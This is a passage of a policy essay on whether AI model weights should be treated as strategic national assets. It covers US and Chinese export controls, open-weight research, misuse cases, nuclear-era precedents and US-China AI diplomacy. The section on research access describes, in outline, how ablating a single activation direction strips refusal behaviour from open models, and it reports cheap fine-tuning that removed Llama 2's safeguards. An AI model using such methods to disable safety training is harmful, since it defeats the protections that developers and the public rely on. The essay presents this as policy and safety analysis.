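| General American ban on Chinese open models | Not law, though some agencies and states ban DeepSeek on official devices |
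| Chinese duty to register open releases of listed technology | In force since 16 October |
| Chinese licence for open releases of restricted models | Draft, with automatic approval promised |

Brookings, a Washington think tank, published an essay calling policies that impede domestic open-weight development the greatest threat to American leadership in AI. That overstates the threat, since American companies lead mainly with closed models. Schiffer, writing in Just Security in August, argues more narrowly that export controls may buy time but cannot determine who leads when developers everywhere build on published models. An American company that stopped publishing its weights would leave much of the open-model market to Chinese developers.

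### Research that needs the weights

Scientists need weights to study how a model works inside. Interpretability researchers record a model's activations, the numbers it calculates in each layer, then alter them and see how the output changes. Customers of a closed model normally see only its answers.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues used this method on 13 open chat models. They compared the activations produced by harmful and harmless requests and found a single pattern that accounted for most of the difference. Removing this pattern stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The study explained why safety training is so fragile, but it also gave anyone with the weights a way to undo that training with little compute. A licensing office would have struggled to allow the useful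 finding while restricting the dangerous one.

Safety researchers also need weights to test defences against tampering. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the British government's AI institute trained several models from scratch without text about biological weapons. The filtered models still resisted learning this material after further training on 300 million tokens of it, though they could use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. Moonshot later took a similar approach and left hacking data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Because such experiments require training a model, they depend on computing power as well as open publication.

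Other scientists can repeat an experiment on a model only if the same model remains available. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a coding model that about a hundred academic papers had used. It restored access for researchers after they protested. During the June 2026 shutdown, anyone halfway through an experiment on Fable 5 had to stop. Published weights avoid this problem because a researcher can store the exact version that produced a result.

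Much interpretability research does not need the newest model. In 2025, Anthropic released its tools for tracing a model's internal steps and demonstrated them on small open models from Google and Meta. A government that delayed only the most dangerous releases would therefore do little harm to most of this research. It would do more harm to studies of behaviour that appears only in very capable models, such as acting differently when they recognise a test. If American companies stopped publishing weights, scientists studying such behaviour would have to use Chinese weights or ask those companies for special access.

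Companies could provide that access on their own servers, letting approved researchers inspect activations without downloading the weights. This protects the weights better than publishing them, but the company chooses who scrutinizes its models and can end a project it dislikes. A law that gave weights special status could require companies to give independent researchers access as a condition of keeping the weights secret. None of the American or Chinese measures so far has done so.

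### Foreign staff and students

If the American government controls closed weights, the deemed export rule also lets it control who may work on them inside the country. The rule usually goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer born in Iran who became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. A large share of staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, but American citizens, permanent residents and refugees are exempt, so the rule mainly affects recent arrivals on work or student visas.

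Universities have more protection because American export rules do not cover technology or software that researchers develop through fundamental research and intend to publish. A Chinese doctoral student in Boston can download Kimi K3, study it, and publish a retrained version without a licence. The exemption does not apply to controlled technology that a company lends for the research. If an American laboratory shared export-controlled closed weights with the student's group, the student could need a licence that American students in the group would not.

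The January 2025 rule's exemption for permanent employees would probably not have covered a student on a one-year project. Since BIS repealed that rule, most foreign staff and students can work with closed weights without a licence, though the June 2026 order showed how suddenly that can change. Encryption controls caused similar trouble in the 1990s, when Peter Junger, a law professor, sued because he believed they prevented him from teaching foreign students.

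Foreign students on temporary visas earn more than half of US doctorates in computer science. A laboratory that expects sudden restrictions on its foreign staff has reason to hire fewer of them or open offices abroad. Supporters of control can reply that insiders do steal technology, as former Google engineer Linwei Ding was convicted of doing. But access limits based on a person's job and conduct would also cover disloyal citizens, whom a nationality rule would miss.

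Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) warn in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that export controls meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. This could happen when companies test their models. Specialists have to read a model's answers to learn whether it gives dangerous biological advice, and an answer that contains controlled information could count as an export if a foreign colleague reads it. A company worried about liability may leave out its best foreign specialist or test less thoroughly. An exemption for approved safety tests would solve this without loosening the rules for anyone else.

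### The case for stopping some releases

In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue for limits on releasing model weights openly because users can get around the safeguards and nobody can recall a released model. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model using one graphics chip and less than $200. The modified model refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests in two standard tests.

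People have already misused open models. The clearest example is the sexual images that NTIA described, which small models can produce and which harm real people. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on one of Meta's Llama models, despite a licence that prohibited military use. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware that used an open Qwen model, through an online host, to write commands for searching infected computers. The team linked the malware with moderate confidence to a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence.

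The commands in the Ukrainian case were simple enough for any competent hacker to write, so the model added little. The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 was far more capable, and it used a closed model. If the group had run an open model on its own computers, there would have been no provider to detect it, so public records probably understate the misuse of open weights. Comparing the two cases is therefore a biased way to judge whether open weights are more dangerous.

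The better argument for limits concerns the next generation of models. GLM-5.3 can already build working attacks on a web browser, and a published model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would be much worse. But other open models may already offer the same help, so officials should ask how much a particular release would add. OpenAI tested this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025 by training the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking. OpenAI found that the model still performed worse than o3, the company's closed model, and added little to what existing open models could do in biology. A law could require outsiders to repeat such a test, because a developer that wants to publish has a reason to find its own model safe.

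People who accept some limits disagree about when to impose them. Tech Policy Press opposes bans but would require developers of open and closed models alike to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Just Security has published a similar argument for choosing how to release each model according to its risks, since some people barred from public files would still get them. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web system Drupal, goes further in *Responsibility follows control*. He supports blocking a release, but only if there is extraordinary evidence of a serious danger that other safeguards could not prevent in time.

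Buytaert's test suits biology better than hacking. A government that delayed a strong hacking model by five months could give it to defenders first so they could repair the flaws it found. Publishing the weights after that would do less damage, and researchers would still get them. Defenders have no comparable repair for a model that explains how to make a dangerous virus, because new vaccines and treatments can take years. A short delay would achieve little, and a longer one would work only if developers in China and elsewhere also held back similar models.

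## Effects on international safety cooperation

Governments would need some understanding with each other to hold back dangerous models in several countries at once. Analysts disagree about whether treating weights as a strategic asset makes such an understanding easier or harder to reach.

Some expect that treating weights as strategic assets would make safety cooperation harder. They think a rival government would see the controls as a bid for supremacy and urge its own developers to go faster. They also expect officials to stop sharing test results and safety methods for fear of giving the asset away, and safety to become another item in trade negotiations. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay mostly about chips, argues that American policy towards China blocks any international safety regime, because no rules can work worldwide without the Chinese government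 and Chinese companies.

The opposite view is that strategic-asset status helps cooperation because it makes developers secure their weights, so the state knows which copies exist and can account for them to other states. This view also assumes that Washington and Beijing both want to keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a May 2026 newsletter article from Geopolitechs, explains that each government would then need the other, because if the United States restricted its models and China did not, a terrorist group could get the same abilities from the Chinese side, and vice versa.

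### Whether controls speed up the race

The two governments seem to be copying each other. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes American officials deciding who may use American models while Beijing moves towards similar controls, with each government fearing that the other will attack its networks. Chinese authorities have told people to uninstall Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon bans Chinese models. China's October 2026 draft also uses the compute threshold from the January 2025 rule.

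But Beijing had its own reasons, such as the sale of Manus, and its draft is much milder than the June order. There is also no sign that controls on weights made either country's developers train faster, since the cost of the largest training runs was already rising about 3.5-fold a year.

The timing of official talks does not fit a simple version of the race argument either. The two governments met on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and then largely stopped talking about it for two years. During that time, the United States restricted chips, but American developers never had to comply with a general control on weights. Talks resumed in 2026, the year of the June order. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, trace the revival to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. The model's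 capabilities seem to have mattered more to the revival than its legal status.

The Cairo Review essay makes the stronger point that if the leading laboratories work in secret, other governments will find it harder to judge how close anyone is to a breakthrough, and a government that fears it is losing might attack a data centre. Anyone can test Kimi K3, so Washington has a fair idea of what Moonshot can do. If China made its best models state secrets, American officials would have to guess at their capabilities, and cautious officials would probably overestimate them. Requiring a licence to export the weights would not have this effect if foreigners could still use the model as a service.

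### Sharing with allies and rivals

Treating a technology as a national asset can quickly end cooperation between allies, as Britain learned in 1946. British scientists had worked on the wartime atomic bomb under an agreement that Roosevelt and Churchill signed in Quebec in 1943. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made bomb data secret at home and stopped American officials from sharing it with other countries. Most members of Congress who passed it did not know about the Quebec agreement. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952.

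A limited arrangement in 1948 reopened exchanges on a few topics. Talks on a fuller one collapsed in 1950, after Klaus Fuchs, a physicist from the British wartime team, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 made Washington more willing to cooperate. Congress amended the law on 2 July 1958, and the next day the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, under which they still share nuclear weapons technology.

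When the United States resumed nuclear cooperation with Britain, American officials could share weapon designs only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" by itself. Britain qualified because it had spent years duplicating American work. No ally now has frontier weights to offer in a similar agreement, and Britain's main contribution would be its AI testers. The Fuchs case also supports the American restrictions, since a secret had leaked through an ally. But a similar twelve-year cut-off would outlast many generations of AI models.

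Governments can share a safety measure without sharing the weapon. American engineers developed locks, called permissive action links, that stop anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. In December 1962 the Pentagon's top lawyer, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear of it. The detailed designs stayed secret. When Chinese scientists showed interest in the locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration considered helping but decided against it.

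By the same reasoning, an American laboratory could explain how its filters catch requests for malicious code without sharing its weights. But some safety knowledge also helps attackers, as the research on removing refusals showed. China's draft restricts the know-how for training the most capable models, which includes safety training, so a Chinese developer might need a licence to show a foreign laboratory how it taught a model to refuse.

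The evidence from 2026 on allied sharing is mixed. The June order covered every "foreign person", wording broad enough to include British government testers, and Washington refused Britain's request for an exemption. Yet less than six weeks later, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 that also compared it with leading American models. The institutes kept working together after the order, but the main subject of their assessment was a Chinese model that anyone could pay to use. Testing an unreleased American model together would be harder, though a law could permit it in advance by exempting named allied institutes.

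### Counting copies

The idea that each state could give an account of its weights comes from nuclear safeguards. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert material to make them. The central tool is a sum that works like a bank statement:

Missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 15, it should have 105. If inspectors measure 97, then 8 kilograms are missing, which the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as enough for one bomb. Measurements are imprecise, so inspectors also use cameras and seals.

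The same calculation does not work for model weights. If a company declares four copies of a model and a thief makes a fifth, inspectors will still find four and calculate that none are missing. A stolen copy also fits on a pocket-sized drive and gives off no radiation.

A digital fingerprint would help inspectors a little. The fingerprint is a short number that a program calculates from a file, and changing a single weight changes it. A government could declare the fingerprint of each frontier model, and inspectors could check that a data centre was running the declared version. But inspectors could not show that no other copy existed, and a thief who retrained the model slightly would have a file that no longer matched.

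Chips are easier to count than copies of model weights. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws as much electricity as a small city, so another state can find it from the air and ask what it is for. Counting chips could therefore support an agreement about large training runs. It would not reveal that someone was running a stolen model, because that can take very few chips. Hyperstack needed only 32 H100s to run Kimi K3.

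According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts worry that joint evaluations could become a way to collect intelligence on Chinese laboratories, and would see any check that requires access to weights, code or training data as crossing a red line. Tests that use only a model's answers are more acceptable, but they make promises harder to enforce. Treating weights as a national asset makes inspection harder still, because it gives officials a formal reason to refuse inspectors. The nuclear precedent is also discouraging, since the states that own nuclear weapons never opened their military stocks to the IAEA's accounting, and the United States and China would be the equivalent states for AI.

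Neither China nor the United States can currently give a full account of its frontier model weights. China requires exports of listed technology to be registered with the Commerce Ministry, but this requirement doesn't cover copies inside the country. The American control on weights would at least have produced licence records, but it ended in November.

### Export-control clubs

Western governments have coordinated export controls before. From 1950 the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which had no treaty. Members kept shared lists of restricted goods, and a member that wanted to sell a listed item had to ask the others, any of whom could object. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.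 Despite such violations, CoCom lasted until March 1994 because its members made most of the advanced technology that Moscow wanted.

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the Cold War body that coordinated Western export controls, in 1996 and is much looser. Its 42 members agree by consensus on which goods and technologies to list, but each decides for itself whether to approve a sale, and no member can veto another's. Russia is a member and China is not. American officials have complained since 2022 that Russia blocks updates to the lists, so in September 2024 the United States imposed its own export controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking tools, exempting countries that adopted equivalent rules.

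Badly drafted Wassenaar controls can also hurt safety work. In 2013 the members listed technology for "intrusion software", meaning tools for breaking into computers. Security researchers protested that they would need licences to tell a foreign software company about a flaw in its product. In 2017 the members added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. If they listed model weights, they could include an equivalent exemption for safety tests from the start.

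A Wassenaar listing for weights looks unlikely while Russia has a veto. A smaller group modelled on the 2024 approach could agree on one, but it would have a weakness CoCom lacked, because China makes strong models and lets its developers give them away. The group could mainly stop developers or thieves from exploiting differences between its members' rules. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes this case for shared rules, noting that people get around purely national controls through gaps between jurisdictions.

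### Keeping models from third parties

The most influential plan for cooperation between rivals is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They compare advanced AI chips to the material for nuclear bombs and want governments to track each chip's location. They also want developers to secure their model weights and build in safeguards to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. They expect the United States and China to share this aim, as the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

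The plan relies on great powers threatening each other. If one state seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, by bombing data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected this. For the threat to work, rivals need to see roughly what is happening in each other's laboratories. That visibility is compatible with security good enough to stop criminals, but hard to reconcile with a strategic-asset status meant to hide everything from Beijing. A government could also mistake an ordinary data centre for a forbidden project and start the conflict it wanted to prevent.

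Both governments have endorsed keeping models from third parties. After the presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a protocol to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". China's Commerce Ministry gave a similar reason for its October draft.

US and Chinese policies do not match the aim of keeping strong hacking models from criminals. Neither government plans to do much about open releases, which are the easiest way for criminals to get such models. MacCarthy and Schonander even advise Washington not to press Beijing about open releases, because China would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. They may be right about the diplomacy, but the two governments would then be cooperating to secure closed weights, which third parties find hardest to get.

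MacCarthy's own proposal deals with this better, and it does not depend on who owns the weights or on counting copies. Independent auditors would test every model for hacking, biological weapons and loss-of-control risks, and American cloud companies and download sites could host a foreign open model only if it passed. China might adopt a similar system or rely on the American one. Beijing would probably want a say in writing the tests. People could still download a failed model from a foreign site.

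### A single Western project

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, examines another way to reduce the number of copies of the weights: merging the leading laboratories in the United States, perhaps with allied governments as partners. A single project would end the race between Western companies, so its managers could slow down for safety without losing customers to a domestic competitor. Beijing would also have one counterpart to negotiate with.

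Forethought tentatively opposes merging frontier AI laboratories into a single project. A merged project might widen the lead over China, or it might alarm Beijing into a larger effort. Fewer sites would make the weights easier to defend, but the project would be a more tempting target. Most clearly, it would concentrate power in whoever ran it, with no rival laboratory to check them.

The history of the atomic bomb gives allies another reason to object. Britain was a partner in the joint project to build it, but an act of Congress later shut it out. A Western AI project would need a treaty that gave partners their own copies of the model or a right to keep using it. More copies would weaken the security that was the reason for merging.

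### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The 2024 talks between the United States and China in Geneva are a poor model for future talks. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss misuse, while the Chinese sent mainly political and foreign policy officials, who complained about American restrictions. The one firm result of that period came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement took a year of diplomacy, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026).

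After the Beijing summit, a Chinese spokesman confirmed on 19 May that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In July the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (quoted in the Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

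Xi's state visit to the United States in September produced written understandings on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text. Under item seven, the two sides set up an AI dialogue to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and agree to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. The text defines neither a frontier model nor an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it isn't clear what each side would have to report. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American version, which is nearly identical. The White House reported that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI.

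The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks contains this. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records only Xi's remark that the countries should communicate more about AI risks and keep AI under human control. It mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

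| Understanding | Form | Anything on weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions, November 2024 | Both governments' statements | No |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Published text from both governments | No |
| Humans in major military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's account of the talks | No |
| Britain's "Manchester Compact" | Proposal | Only a general aim of keeping AI from bad actors |

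An incident channel could still be useful for weights. If thieves took an American model, a call to Beijing might stop Chinese officials from mistaking a criminal's attack for an American one. But the American official making the call would have to admit the loss and possibly describe what the model can do. Secrecy rules would slow the call unless someone had been authorized in advance to make it.

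### Safety talks and trade talks

The fear that safety would become entangled with trade has partly come true. Bessent leads the AI talks for the United States and is also in charge of much of the trade negotiation. An analysis from Shanghai's Fudan University, citing Reuters, reports that the two countries' trade teams now coordinate AI issues, and it predicts that the dialogue will lean towards export controls. It attributes the arrangement to the trade teams' frequent meetings and stable channel. September's list includes both the AI dialogue and a $30 billion tariff reduction.

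MacCarthy and Schonander would keep three subjects out of the safety talks: chip controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. They want each side to explain its tests and safeguards without demanding anything in return. Treating weights as strategic assets makes it harder to keep safety separate from trade. For example, if a Chinese company stole a model's weights, the theft would be a trade grievance, and also a safety problem if criminals might use them.

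So far the bargaining has been about chips. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Washington tightened its chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting, and its new chip rule took effect the day the presidents met. The rule did not prevent the understanding that Bessent described. He insisted that competition would not affect that understanding, and in the same interview said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

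There is no public evidence that either government has offered to loosen a control on weights in return for something else. China might use its draft list for such a trade. The ministries published it three weeks after the September visit, and comments closed four days before the Shenzhen meeting. Rong reads the list partly as a bargaining chip. That may be right, and leaving the list unfinished gives Beijing something to soften. The American side has little to trade because its general control on weights no longer exists.

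The controls have had a clearer effect on access for defenders. Anthropic gave Mythos to organisations in 15 countries but to none from China, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request. Triolo calls Chinese access "politically radioactive" in Washington. The company made these decisions itself, before the June order, and formal status as a strategic asset would make them harder to reverse. An American team that finds a flaw in software used in both countries can still report it to the Chinese maintainers without sharing the model it used.

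### Britain's proposed compact

Britain wants to turn these bilateral understandings into a wider agreement. It takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" there. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain is also offering other countries the help of its AI Security Institute, which is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

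The compact would work with some forms of asset status but not others. If a company needed a licence to send its weights abroad, it could still let outside experts query the model on its own servers. If the weights and everything known about them were state secrets, the public could not learn the risks, and the independent experts would need security clearances from the government whose model they were checking.

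Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Neither country joined the declaration on military AI at a February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The international network of AI safety institutes, founded in 2024, left China out. But a G20 agreement might suit Beijing better than a deal with Washington alone. Geopolitechs describes Chinese worries that a two-power arrangement would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries, and that Congress or a later president could undo it.

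Other G20 members that depend on American or Chinese models may hesitate to sign safety standards that American or Chinese officials could later use to justify cutting them off. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, compares American control of frontier models to China's control of magnets, a supply that one government can cut off or restore as it likes. Britain, which failed to get an exemption in June, could reasonably ask for a clause requiring any safety suspension to come with evidence and notice to the affected governments.
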